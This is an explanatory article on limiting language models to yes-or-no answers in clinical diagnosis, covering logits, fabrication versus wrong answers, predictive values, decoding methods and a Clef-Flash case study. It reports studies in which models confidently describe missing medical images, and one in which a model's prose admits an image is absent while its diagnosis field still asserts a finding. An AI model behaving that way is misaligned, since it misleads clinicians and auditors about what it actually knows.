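# Restricting language models to yes-or-no answers in medical diagnosis

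## How a language model answers a clinical question, and what counts as a hallucination

A large language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given a passage, it computes the probability of each possible next word, and it can write an answer to a question by adding one word at a time. Researchers have tested such models on medical diagnosis, which means identifying the disease that explains a patient's symptoms, history and test results. In *Large language models for disease diagnosis*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found such studies in 19 clinical specialties, and most of the studies used written records.

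A language model usually answers a clinical question in free text that reads much like a colleague's opinion. The answer can include false details, such as a test nobody ran or a journal article that does not exist. One way to prevent this is to let the model answer only "yes" or "no" to a fixed question. That answer can still be wrong, and it comes without reasons that a doctor who doubts it could check. Whether the restriction is worthwhile depends on how often each kind of error happens and how much harm it does.

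In an invented example, a thousand patients come to hospital with complaints such as breathlessness or chest pain, and a model is asked the same question about each one: "Does this patient have a pulmonary embolism?" A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung. It can kill, and its symptoms resemble those of many milder conditions. Twenty of the thousand patients have one.

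### From the question to the first word

One of the thousand is a woman of 58. Her record lists two days of breathlessness, a pulse of 110 and a swollen left calf. Nobody has scanned her chest yet. *Speech and Language Processing*, a textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), describes the steps that lead from a typed question to an answer, and they are the same for her case as for any other.

The software first assembles a prompt from the developer's standing instructions, the record and the question, in that order. It then splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an index number in the model's vocabulary, a fixed list that often has more than 100,000 entries. The software replaces each number with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers learned in training. The vectors then pass through the layers of a neural network. Each layer recomputes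 every vector using the vectors of the tokens before it, so by the end the vector at the last position depends on everything in the prompt, including the pulse, the calf and the wording of the question. This last vector is the hidden state from which the model predicts its next token.

The final layer turns the hidden state into scores. For every token in the vocabulary it holds a list of weights as long as the hidden state. It multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the products, and the sum is that token's logit, its raw score for coming next. Logits can be negative and have no fixed total, so a function with the name softmax converts them into probabilities:

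pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / [exp(u₁) + exp(u₂) + … + exp(uₙ)]

Here uᵢ is the logit of token i and n is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. The exponential function makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose the vocabulary had only four tokens, with logits of 2.0 for "Yes", 1.0 for "No", 0.5 for "The" and −0.5 for "Based". The exponentials are about 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.61, which add up to roughly 12.4. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.60 for "Yes", 0.22 for "No", 0.13 for "The" and 0.05 for "Based".

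That 0.60 is the probability that "Yes" is the next token, not the probability that the woman has a clot. A programmer can change it without changing her record, usually by adjusting the temperature, which Jurafsky and Martin describe as a number by which the software divides every logit before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the same four logits give "Yes" a probability of 0.84. At a temperature of 10, the probability drops to 0.28, only slightly higher than that of "No".

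The software then picks a token. It can always take the most probable one, but that tends to produce bland, repetitive text, so it more commonly draws at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random drawing and a temperature of 1, the same record and question would yield "Yes" as the first word in about six runs out of ten. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the prompt and runs the network again on the longer text, repeating this until the model produces a special token that marks the end of the answer.

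A program can also take its answer from the model's next-token probabilities, before the model writes anything. Jurafsky and Martin classify the sentiment of a sentence by comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token and taking the larger. A yes-or-no diagnosis can work the same way. For the woman with the swollen calf, "Yes" has a probability of 0.60 and "No" has 0.22, so the program answers "Yes", and the model never generates the responses that might have started with "The" or "Based".

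### Where an invented detail gets in

Now the model can write freely, and it picks "Yes", then a full stop, then "The". Doctors usually look for a pulmonary embolism with a CT pulmonary angiogram, a scan of the lung arteries, and written accounts of patients with clots mention it very often. So after "Yes. The", the token "CT" may well be probable even though this woman has had no CT. Once the model has picked "CT", that token becomes part of the text it uses for every later prediction. Sentences that begin this way usually report a finding, so a continuation such as "angiogram shows a clot in the right lower lobe" now fits well.

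No step in the cycle compares the sentence with the record. The record is in the prompt, so it influences the probabilities, and a good model will often stay close to it. But the probabilities also depend on everything the model has learned about how such answers usually run. Random drawing adds a further risk, because the software occasionally picks an improbable token and the rest of the answer has to follow from it. Always taking the most probable token removes that risk, but the answer still isn't checked against the record, and "CT" may be the most probable token.

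In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models questions about images from 20 fields, including medicine, without supplying the images. The leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, confidently described details of the missing images more than 60% of the time on average. When the prompts included extra instructions of a kind common in testing, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

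When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose a missing chest X-ray, heart tracing, brain scan, tissue slide or skin photograph, it diagnosed disease far more often than it answered "normal", and the diagnoses included heart attacks and melanoma. These results show that a model can describe a source in detail without having it. But the test was harsh, because the question presupposed an image that was not there, so the rates do not estimate how often a model with a complete written record will make up a scan.

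### Fabricated claims and wrong answers

Two different things can go wrong in the woman's case, and they call for different checks.

A *fabricated claim* is a generated statement that neither the patient's record nor medical knowledge supports. For example, "The CT angiogram shows a clot in the right lower lobe" is fabricated because the woman had no angiogram. *Beyond Literal Summarization (2026)*, a paper on generating clinical notes automatically, repeats an older distinction between text that contradicts its source and text that adds to it. Either kind can be a fabricated claim, but an addition is not always a fault. "Clots in the lung often start in the leg" is not in the woman's record but is medically sound, so the definition has to include medical knowledge as well as the record.

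A *wrong answer* is a permitted answer that does not match the patient's true condition. If the model answers only "yes" and the woman has pneumonia and no clot, the answer is wrong, but the model has not made up a scan, symptom or citation. The answer may even have been reasonable given her calf and pulse. Someone can catch a fabricated claim by reading the record, but to catch this wrong answer they have to find out whether the woman has a clot.

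Either error can occur without the other. If the woman had really had a clot, the sentence about the angiogram would have been a fabrication supporting a correct diagnosis, which is perhaps the hardest case to notice because it causes no immediate harm. *Hearsay (2026)*, which repeats the missing-image test with models that must fill in a diagnosis field as well as write prose, shows that the field and the prose can also disagree. In one condition, in 66% of the fabrications by Anthropic's model Claude, the prose acknowledged that the image was missing but the field still contained a diagnosis, so an auditor who read only the prose would have missed them.

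Medical writers often use "hallucination" for both wrong answers and invented facts. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) applies the word to any misleading medical content that a model generates. *CuraView* (2026), a system for checking clinical documents, sorts hallucinations into seven types, including "diagnosis_error" and "invented_fact". *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) tests ten models on 1,000 questions about medical images and scores them by accuracy. The best model reached 72.9%. Under this scoring, a wrong choice counts as a hallucination even if the model invented nothing.

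Researchers outside medicine also disagree about what counts as a hallucination. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) reviewed papers on text with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025 and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. They also surveyed 24 first authors. Twenty-three thought that researchers should separate hallucination from openly expressed uncertainty, and four had done so in their own work. Kim, Gal and colleagues propose defining hallucination as confident incorrectness, where an answer is confident if it does not explicitly express doubt. This definition works well for free text, but when a model may only print "yes" or "no", every wrong answer counts as a hallucination because the model cannot express doubt.

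Some specialists in medical imaging define hallucination more narrowly. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2026), in *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging*, reserve the term for realistic-looking abnormalities that the software has made up. If the software erases a real lesion, they call that serious error an illusion. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* also counts invented findings separately from mistakes about the type of scan or the part of the body. Across 2,520 assessments, invented findings appeared in 74.4% and those mistakes in 4.6%.

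The narrow sense of hallucination, a fabricated claim, is much more useful for judging a yes-or-no restriction than the broad sense, which counts any wrong answer. If a restricted model gets 100 of the 1,000 patients wrong, its hallucination rate is 0% in the narrow sense and 10% in the broad sense. A vendor could quote the first figure and a critic the second for the same system.

### A yes-or-no question as a diagnostic test

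A model that can answer only "yes" or "no" resembles a blood test that comes back positive or negative, and medicine has standard measures for such tests. *Prevalence* is the share of a group that has the disease, here 20 in 1,000, or 2%. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease who get a "yes". *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease who get a "no".

If the model has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, it answers "yes" for 18 of the 20 patients with a clot and "no" for the other 2. Of the 980 patients without a clot, it answers "no" for 882 and "yes" for 98.

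| | Clot | No clot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model answers "yes" | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| Model answers "no" | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The doctor on duty knows the model's answer but not which column the patient belongs to, and so needs the figures for the rows. The *positive predictive value*, the share of "yes" answers that are right, is 18 out of 116, or 15.5%. The *negative predictive value*, the share of "no" answers that are right, is 882 out of 884, or 99.8%.

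People tend to expect something near 90% for both. *Clinical expertise and cognitive reflection predict fewer misconceptions in Bayesian diagnostic reasoning* illustrates this mistake with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. About 86% of patients with the cancer test positive. Concluding from this that a positive result almost certainly means cancer confuses the chance of a positive result given the disease with the chance of the disease given a positive result. In the table, the first is calculated from the "clot" column and the second from the "yes" row, which includes 98 healthy people.

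The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

With the figures above, this is 0.018 / (0.018 + 0.098), again 15.5%. The arithmetic is easier to follow with odds. Before the model answers, the odds of a clot are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A "yes" is nine times as likely for a patient with a clot as for one without (90% against 10%), so it multiplies the odds by nine, to 9 to 49, which still leaves a clot improbable.

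Positive predictive value depends heavily on prevalence. In a group in which 20% have a clot, the same model would produce 180 true and 80 false "yes" answers per thousand people, a positive predictive value of 69%. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 paper on reporting the performance of clinical AI, gives an example with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 87.5%, both worse than the model's, and a positive predictive value of 61.5%. These figures imply a prevalence of about 20%. A weaker test can therefore have four times the positive predictive value of a better one if more of the people tested have the disease.

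A hospital seldom knows its prevalence exactly. *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* treats sensitivity and specificity as reliably known and prevalence as uncertain. If 1% of the thousand patients had clots, only 8% of "yes" answers would be right; at 4%, 27% would be right. Sensitivity and specificity are less certain for a language model than for a blood test, since rewording a question can change the answer.

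Overall accuracy doesn't show most of this. The model in the table is right about 900 of 1,000 patients, or 90%. A program that answered "no" for everyone would score 98% but miss all 20 clots.

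## Choosing the question and restricting the answer

A developer can put almost any clinical question into yes-or-no form, but only some questions suit it. "Does this patient have a pulmonary embolism?" suits it because the question names one disease and a scan can later show whether the answer was right. A question about a finding in the record, such as "Does the record mention a swollen calf?", also works because anyone can check the answer by reading the record. A question about the future works if it names an event and a time limit, as "Will this patient die within 30 days of admission?" does. A question such as "Is this patient at risk of a clot?" suits the form poorly because everyone is at some risk, so no later event could show that "yes" was wrong.

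The question should also specify the present illness. If the record contains the words "history of pulmonary embolism" from an illness in 2019, a model could reasonably answer "yes" to a loosely worded question about clots, even if the patient has only pneumonia today.

"What is wrong with this woman?" calls for a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases that could explain a patient's complaints, so it can't be answered yes or no. Neither can "Which test should she have next?" A developer can rewrite the second question as "Should she have a CT angiogram now?", but no scan result can settle that. The right answer depends on the radiation, the cost, the wait for the scanner and how many needless scans the hospital will accept for each clot found. It is usually better to ask the model whether she has a clot and let the hospital decide what probability justifies a scan.

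### Splitting a differential into separate questions

A differential can become a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each disease on the list. Suppose the model gives the woman with the swollen calf a probability of 0.6 for a pulmonary embolism, 0.5 for pneumonia and 0.3 for heart failure. These can add up to 1.4 because each question has its own prompt and calculation, in which only "yes" and "no" have to sum to 1. The result for one disease doesn't constrain the results for the others.

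A total above 1 can be correct, because a patient can have a clot and pneumonia at once. The total is then the number of these diseases she would have on average. But if the doctor wants to know which single disease explains the breathlessness, only one answer can be right, so the probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Dividing each by 1.4 gives 0.43, 0.36 and 0.21, but this is correct only if she has exactly one of the three diseases, and the model was not asked whether she does.

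False alarms also accumulate as a model is asked about more diseases. If it has a specificity of 90% on each of ten diseases and its errors are independent, a patient with none of the diseases has a 65% chance of getting at least one false "yes" (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Real errors probably overlap, which would lower the figure, but a long list of questions will still produce many more false alarms than one question.

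The alternative is to ask a single question with all the diseases as permitted answers. The probabilities then sum to 1 by construction, but this requires assuming that the patient has exactly one disease and that it is on the list.

### The same question in other words

Even a question about a documented finding can be ambiguous, because "no" may mean that the doctor looked and found nothing or that nobody wrote anything down. Murin (2026), in *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction*, measured how much this ambiguity matters. Models read discharge summaries from MIMIC-IV, a database of patients at one US hospital, and filled in 17 flags for each summary, such as kidney injury, shock and cognitive impairment. For each flag, the models could answer "yes", "no" or "not documented".

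Murin wrote three prompts for the same flags. One described the task in ordinary prose, one told the model to quote the relevant passages first, and one was a questionnaire. Two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 processed 1,500 summaries with each prompt. Both ran at a temperature of zero, so random sampling does not explain the differences.

The measure of agreement was Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by luck:

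κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two prompts each produce "yes" for 10% of patients, their answers will agree for 82% of patients by chance (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Actual agreement of 91% then gives a kappa of only 0.5. Across Murin's flags and pairs of prompts, the median kappa was 0.69 for the small model and 0.68 for the large one. Answers to different prompts agreed more with the larger model on some flags, such as cognitive impairment, but less on others.

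In a pool of 6,500 summaries, only 1.9% of the disagreements between prompts were outright contradictions, "yes" against "no". Another 29.4% were "yes" against "not documented", and 68.6% were "no" against "not documented". When Murin merged "no" and "not documented" into "not yes", the number of disagreements fell from 24,523 to 7,688. The median kappa on the 1,500 summaries rose to 0.81 for the small model and 0.91 for the large one.

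This result is fairly encouraging for a yes-or-no system if its designers only need to know whether a finding is present. If they also need to know whether a doctor ruled something out, they should ask that separately or allow a third answer such as "unclear". However, Murin merged the labels afterwards and did not test a prompt limited to two values, so a real yes-or-no prompt might behave differently. The study also measured agreement rather than accuracy, and three prompts can produce the same wrong answer.

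Changing the model affected the answers more than rewording the prompt. With the prompt held fixed, the kappa between the small and the large model ranged from 0.32 to 0.43, rising to about 0.7 after the merger. When the models chose the main reason for admission from a list of 47, rewording the prompt changed the large model's choice in about one summary in eight, while switching from one model to the other changed it in nearly half. A hospital that has tested a question on one model therefore has to test it again when the supplier replaces that model.

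### An instruction in the prompt

After choosing a question, a developer can restrict the answer in four ways. They differ in how much access to the model they require and in what each answer costs.

| Method | What the developer needs | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | Any access to the model, even a chat window | A short reply, and a program to read it |
| Constrained decoding | Control over how the software picks tokens, or a provider that offers this | A short reply |
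| Comparing the logits of "yes" and "no" | The model's scores for chosen tokens | One run of the network, with no writing |
| Classification head | The model's weights and a set of labelled cases | Training, then one run of the network per patient |

The easiest way to restrict the answer is to add "Answer only yes or no" to the prompt. The model writes its reply as usual, and a program searches the reply for one of the two words. But the instruction only changes the probabilities of the next tokens and blocks none of them. The model can still write "Yes, although pneumonia is also possible" or suggest that the patient see a doctor, and some replies give neither a clear yes nor a clear no.

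Searching a model's output for "yes" or "no" can also go wrong. In *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE*, Jayakumar and Thilak (2026) tested five models that answer questions about photographs, such as whether a kitchen scene contains a refrigerator. For one of them, InstructBLIP, the text being searched did not begin with the model's answer, so the search program took the first "yes" or "no" from the wrong place. Scored this way, InstructBLIP did no better than a program that always answers "yes". It did much better when the researchers read its answers from its logits.

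### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding stops a model from producing any token outside the permitted answers. Before applying softmax, the software sets the logit of every forbidden token to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so softmax gives those tokens zero probability and divides the full probability among the permitted tokens. If the answers are "yes" and "no", the model chooses between them in one step, and the software then permits only the token that ends the reply. For a longer answer such as "not documented", the software must work out at every step which tokens could continue a permitted answer.

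The output is always "yes" or "no", so the developer doesn't need a program to search the text for the answer. But the model must give one of these answers even when it would otherwise have written "I cannot tell from this record". A reader who sees only "yes" can't distinguish that case from one in which "yes" was nearly certain.

Developers also have to turn off random drawing, or the same patient could get "yes" in one run and "no" in the next.

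The probabilities from constrained decoding are a poor guide to confidence, because blocking some tokens inflates the probabilities of the others. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) describes a method that runs the model over the finished answer again with no tokens blocked, then calculates the confidence from the probabilities of that second run. This requires an extra run of the model per patient.

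### Comparing the logits of "yes" and "no"

Reading the answer from the next-token probabilities, before the model writes anything, takes only one run of the network. To express the result as a probability, the software applies softmax to the logits of "yes" and "no" alone:

P(yes) = exp(u_yes) / [exp(u_yes) + exp(u_no)]

Dividing the original probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no" gives the same result. Suppose a model reads the record of the woman with the swollen calf and gives "yes" a next-token probability of 0.30, "no" 0.15 and everything else 0.55. The two permitted answers total 0.45, so after the restriction "yes" has a probability of 0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67 and "no" has 0.15 / 0.45 = 0.33.

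Restricting the answer raises the probability of "yes" from 0.30 to 0.67, but "yes" is still twice as probable as "no", as it was before, so the rise is not new evidence of a clot.

Much of the discarded 0.55 could belong to tokens such as "The" or "Based", which begin sentences that would have reached a yes or no a few words later. If the whole 0.55 had led to "yes", the model would have answered "yes" 85% of the time when sampled at random. If it had all led to "no", the model would have answered "yes" only 30% of the time, and the restricted answer would be the opposite of what the model usually writes. Some of the 0.55 could also belong to "Possibly", to "I", as in "I cannot diagnose this patient", or to a space or line break with no medical meaning.

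The restricted figure cannot distinguish these cases. A model that gave "yes" a probability of 0.0002 and "no" 0.0001 would also produce 0.67 and 0.33. *Coherence Under Commitment* (2026), a study of logical reasoning that scores models this way, lists the lost probability as a known drawback. It uses the two-answer score anyway because it makes models with different vocabularies easier to compare.

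#### Spellings

The worked example treats "yes" as one token, but a vocabulary usually has several tokens for the word. "Yes" and "yes", each with and without a space in front, have separate index numbers, and so do the four forms of "no". The model may use only one of these forms after a given prompt.

Jayakumar and Thilak measured what happens when a program compares the wrong tokens. They gave the model LLaVA-1.5 three sets of 3,000 questions about photographs and compared the logits of lower-case "yes" and "no" without a leading space, but the model always wrote the capitalised forms with a leading space. On the hardest set, it answered "No" to 1,644 questions, and the faulty comparison turned 924 of those answers (56%) into "yes". This raised the share of "yes" answers from 45% to 76%, although the model had not changed and the correct answer was "yes" to only half the questions.

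Index numbers that are right for one model can also fail on another. When the researchers used all eight of LLaVA's index numbers on two models with different vocabularies, the comparison never correctly reported that an object was in the picture. They recommend looking up the index numbers in each model's vocabulary and logging the token the model produces.

The program must also combine the spellings of each word, in one of two ways. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) adds the probabilities of the capitalised, lower-case and spaced forms. Jayakumar and Thilak take the highest logit among the forms of "yes" and the highest among the forms of "no", because a model that always picks its most probable token would write one of those two forms.

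The two rules can give different answers. Suppose the 0.30 for "yes" is split across three spellings, with 0.12, 0.10 and 0.08, while the 0.15 for "no" all belongs to one spelling. Taking the highest gives "no", but adding up gives "yes". Adding up seems better for a diagnosis, since capitalization has no bearing on whether the woman has a clot. The highest-logit rule is right for predicting what the model would write.

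A longer answer such as "not documented" tends to score lower than a short one whatever the patient's condition, because its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each of which is at most 1. *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* largely removes the effect of length by using the geometric mean of the token probabilities. In a yes-or-no system, it is simpler to choose answers that are one token each.

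### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Constrained decoding and logit comparison both rely on the first token of the reply. Researchers have checked whether that token matches the answer the same model gives when it writes freely.

In early 2024, a model's most probable first token often did not match its written answer. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave multiple-choice questions to six models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families. They compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the choice in the written reply. On questions about public issues, the two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 model and in 13.3% for the largest. On a test of general knowledge, the smallest model scored 41.0% on its written answers and 34.9% on its first tokens. Some of the mismatch came from refusals, because the first-token method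 picked a letter even when the model would have declined to answer.

Telling the models to begin with a single letter reduced the mismatch for most of them but did not remove it. Showing them a sample question was often worse. When the sample ended in "Answer: C", the largest Llama 2 model's first-token choice was C about 85% of the time, compared with 32% with the plain instruction. A clinical prompt with one solved case ending in "yes" could cause a similar bias. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that written answers also changed less than first-token answers when the question's format changed, and it advises against using first tokens alone.

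These models are very old, and newer results are mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) ran the same kind of check on several versions of OLMo-2, an open model, and found that the logits matched the written answer about 99% of the time.

If the prompt contains a second question, a model can put nearly all its probability on answers that aren't permitted. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models a multiple-choice exam question and asked them to forecast how many readers out of 100 would get it right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. The exam question ended with its own instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and many of the models followed that instruction first. For the smallest Qwen3 model tested, the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of about 3 in 10¹⁵ on a typical question.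 The scoring program rescaled those probabilities to sum to 1 and reported a forecast.

The forecasts from that position were no better than guessing. Three Qwen3 models averaged an AUROC of 0.49, while guessing gives 0.5. AUROC here is the chance that a question the reader got right received a higher forecast than one the reader got wrong.

Guo and colleagues did not use medical records, which contain many forms with their own questions. If a triage sheet pasted into the prompt ends with "Pregnant? Answer Y or N", a model might answer that question before the one about the clot.

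One remedy is to write the start of the reply for the model, for example "The answer to the question about pulmonary embolism is:". The next token is then much more likely to be "yes" or "no", because "The" and "Based" no longer fit. Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues tested this on eight open models and 14 sets of questions in *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025). Every model's average accuracy rose, by 1.8 to 25.9 percentage points. The prewritten opening was also more dependable than an instruction in the prompt. On a general-knowledge test, the instruction raised Gemma-2-9B's score from 33.9% to 70.2% but lowered Mistral-Nemo-12B's from 65.1% to 58.1%. With the prewritten opening, Gemma scored 72.1% and Mistral-Nemo scored 66.0%.

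The opening also helps with a subtler fault that Cappelletti and colleagues describe, in which the first token is a permitted answer but means something else. In their example, a program would record "A possible answer could be C" as A. Similarly, if a reply to a yes-or-no question started "No doubt this is an embolism", a program would record it as "no".

In Guo and colleagues' forecasting test, a prewritten opening moved most of the probability back onto the permitted numbers for a typical question in all nine models. The average AUROC of the three Qwen3 models rose to 0.62, which is still weak, and the forecasts were slightly less accurate than a constant guess of 50%. The opening ensured that the program scored the intended question, but the model could still be unable to answer it.

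Guo and colleagues suggest adding up the original probabilities of the permitted answers before rescaling them, and treating a total below 0.5 as a warning. The total for the woman in the worked example, 0.45, is just below that threshold. The scores can still be useful when the total is low. In another of their tests, "True" and "False" together had a typical probability of less than one in ten million, but comparing the two separated the models' right answers from their wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.86. A low total is a reason to read what the model would have written without the restriction, and then to test the scores against known diagnoses.

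This check requires access to the model's scores. If a company provides only the finished text, a developer cannot see the discarded probability and has to compare restricted answers with free-text ones instead.

### A trained classification head

The last method replaces the final layer with a classification head, or adds the head beside it. The head works the same way as the final layer, but for a yes-or-no question it can have just two lists of weights, one for each answer, instead of one for every token in the vocabulary. Its only outputs are the two answers, so there is no 0.55 to discard and no spelling to look up.

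The new weights start out meaningless, so the developer trains them on patients whose diagnosis is known. For each patient the software calculates a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the head gave to the right answer. A probability of 0.67 for the right answer gives a loss of 0.40, and 0.33 gives 1.11. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss and repeats this over the whole training set several times. It can adjust the rest of the network as well, though that may damage the model's ability to write.

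Labelled cases are often the hardest part to obtain. At a prevalence of 2%, a thousand patients include only 20 with clots. With so few, a head can easily learn an incidental pattern in the data, such as the template one department uses for its notes, and fail at another hospital. A simple head also answers only the question it was trained on.

#### Clef-Flash

Some newer models avoid that last limit by reading the permitted answers as part of the prompt. Cloudflare's *Introducing Clef* (2026) announced two of these "decision models", Clef and the smaller Clef-Flash, on 1 October. Cloudflare also published Clef's weights under a licence that lets anyone download and modify them.

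Ahmed (2026), in *Is a 9B Decision Foundation Model Needed for Symptom-to-Disease Classification?*, adapted Clef-Flash to choose among 24 diseases. The model consists of a language model with 9 billion weights, Qwen3.5-9B, and a scoring head in place of the part that writes. Its input is one text that contains the patient's description, the question and the names of all 24 diseases. The language model turns every token of this text into a hidden state. The head then forms a vector for each disease from the disease's name and the question, and two of its layers let each of these vectors draw on the tokens of the description. Four further layers produce a single vector that summarises the question and the evidence. The score of disease k is:

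zₖ = s₁ · cos(ℓₖ, q + g) + w · [s₂ · cos(f, oₖ) + m(f, oₖ)]

Here cos measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. The first term compares the name of the disease, ℓₖ, with the question, q, and the last hidden state, g, much as an ordinary final layer scores a word. The second term compares the summary of the evidence, f, with oₖ, the disease's vector after it has been updated with information from the description. The function m is a small neural network meant to capture relationships that direction alone would miss. Training sets the scales s₁ and s₂ and the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1. Softmax converts the 24 scores into probabilities that sum to 1. The whole calculation takes one run of the network.

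The data were 1,200 first-person descriptions, 50 for each disease, averaging 31 words. They come from Symptom2Disease, a public collection that does not document who wrote them. Ahmed trained the model on 960 descriptions and tested it on the other 240. Training adjusted the head and some small matrices added to the language model, while the 9 billion original weights stayed fixed in compressed form. Training took 35 minutes on one consumer graphics card.

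Before training, Clef-Flash got 65.00% of the test cases right. It did badly on some diseases, and in a separate run through Cloudflare's own service it missed every case of asthma. After training it got 95.42% right, or 229 of 240, including all ten asthma cases. Six of the 11 errors involved dengue, and in nine of the 11 the true disease was among the model's top three. The model mistook one patient's high blood pressure for a drug reaction, and Ahmed could find no obvious clinical explanation for that error.

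Ahmed then trained much simpler programs on the same 960 descriptions. They count the words and pairs of neighbouring words in a text, give more weight to those that are rare across the collection, and add up a score for each disease. Two such programs, a linear support vector machine and a logistic regression, each got 237 of 240 right (98.75%) and took less than a thousandth of a second per patient on a laptop.

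If anything, the comparison favors Clef-Flash. Ahmed measured its accuracy on the 240 test cases after each of five rounds of training and kept the version with the highest score. Choosing a version this way tends to inflate the result, because the highest score may be partly due to luck on those cases. The effect was probably small here, since the scores after the fourth and fifth rounds were identical. Ahmed chose the simple programs' settings using only the training data, so their results were not inflated in this way. However, the difference between 11 errors and 3 is small, and Ahmed had not kept the individual predictions needed for a direct statistical comparison.

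The result reflects the test more than the abilities of large models. In a 31-word description, a phrase such as "silvery scales" is almost enough to identify psoriasis, and a program can find it by counting words. Hospital records are longer and contain many negations. A program that counts words will register "swelling" and "calf" in "no swelling in either calf", while a language model might read the sentence correctly. Ahmed did not test this, so whether the larger model would do better on real records remains unknown.

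Ahmed also did not check whether the probabilities were trustworthy, and one example gives reason to doubt them. When the silvery scales were removed from an invented description of psoriasis, leaving only an itchy, cracked and bleeding rash, the model gave impetigo, a bacterial skin infection, a probability of 99.59%, though a doctor would probably still have considered several diseases.

The fixed list of 24 diseases includes neither pulmonary embolism nor an entry for "none of these". If the woman with the swollen calf described her breathlessness to this model, it would have to divide all the probability among other diseases.

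## Which errors the restriction prevents and which remain

A model that can print only "yes" or "no" cannot fabricate details, such as a clot on a scan or a trial reported in a journal. For the woman with the swollen calf, the free-text answer began with "Yes" and then described an angiogram she never had. Software that stops the model after the first word would prevent that false description.

Restricting the model to yes or no removes the invented scan but does not correct the answer. The model produced the "yes" before writing anything about a scan, so the scan did not influence it.

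None of the wrong answers in the table of 1,000 patients counts as a fabrication. But each of the 98 false "yes" answers asserts a disease that the patient does not have, and could lead to a needless scan or dose of blood thinner. The two false "no" answers miss a disease that could kill the patient.

A model restricted to yes-or-no answers can still fabricate, but only about what the developer asks, because the question supplies the content of the answer. If the question is "Does the record mention a CT angiogram?" and the record doesn't mention one, "yes" is a fabricated claim. A model writing free text can invent any number of findings. A model that fills in 17 yes-or-no flags about a record can invent at most 17, and a reader can check each of them against the record.

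### How much fabrication there is to remove

Fabrication has been very common in free-text readings of medical images. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology*, the source of the 74.4% figure for invented findings, tested seven models on 180 images, 60 each of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. Two radiologists had chosen each image because it clearly showed the disease. Each model read every image twice, first with a prompt that asked only for the most likely diagnosis, then with one that also gave the patient's age, sex and complaint and asked which finding had led to the diagnosis. Two radiologists recorded a fabrication whenever a model reported a finding that was absent from the image.

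The models fabricated findings in 81.4% of readings without the patient's details and in 67.4% with them. The best model, Gemini 2.0, fabricated them in 51.7% of readings over both conditions. In 885 of 1,260 readings, the radiologists judged the findings plausible for the model's diagnosis, whether or not they were there, so many of the false descriptions would have been hard to catch without looking at the image.

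Limiting every answer to a disease name would have removed the invented findings from the 1,875 readings that contained them. The diagnosis was wrong in 2,084 of the 2,520 readings, though, and removing the description would not have corrected it. The models date from the winter of 2024–25 and received only one image per patient, so neither error rate is a good estimate for a current model with a full record.

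### A theorem about generated errors

There is also a mathematical reason to expect errors in free text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that a model's rate of generated errors is at least about twice its error rate at judging whether a response is valid. This result doesn't apply to yes-or-no diagnosis, even though judging validity is also a yes-or-no task, and its exact statement shows why.

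The theorem concerns a base model, which has learned to imitate a large body of text but has had no further training. Each prompt has a set of valid responses and a set of plausible errors, and the training text contains only valid responses. Half of the judging test consists of prompts with responses drawn from the training distribution, and the other half consists of prompts with an error picked at random from that prompt's set. The base model serves as the judge. A response counts as "valid" if the model gives it a probability above 1/K, and as an error otherwise.

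With these definitions, the theorem is:

E ≥ 2J − k/K − δ

- E is the probability that the model generates an error.
- J is the share of the judging test that the model gets wrong.
- k is the largest number of valid responses to any prompt.
- K is the smallest number of erroneous responses to any prompt.
- δ is the difference between two shares: the share of the model's own responses with a probability above 1/K, and the share of training responses with a probability above 1/K.

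The last term, δ, is a weak measure of calibration. Kalai and colleagues show that it should be small after ordinary training, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by rescaling its probabilities.

The proof handles responses above and below the threshold separately. Above it, the judge's mistakes are errors it accepts as valid. Errors make up half of the test and every prompt has at least K of them, so given the prompt, a particular error appears in the test with probability at most 1/(2K). The model generates that error with probability above 1/K, at least twice as often.

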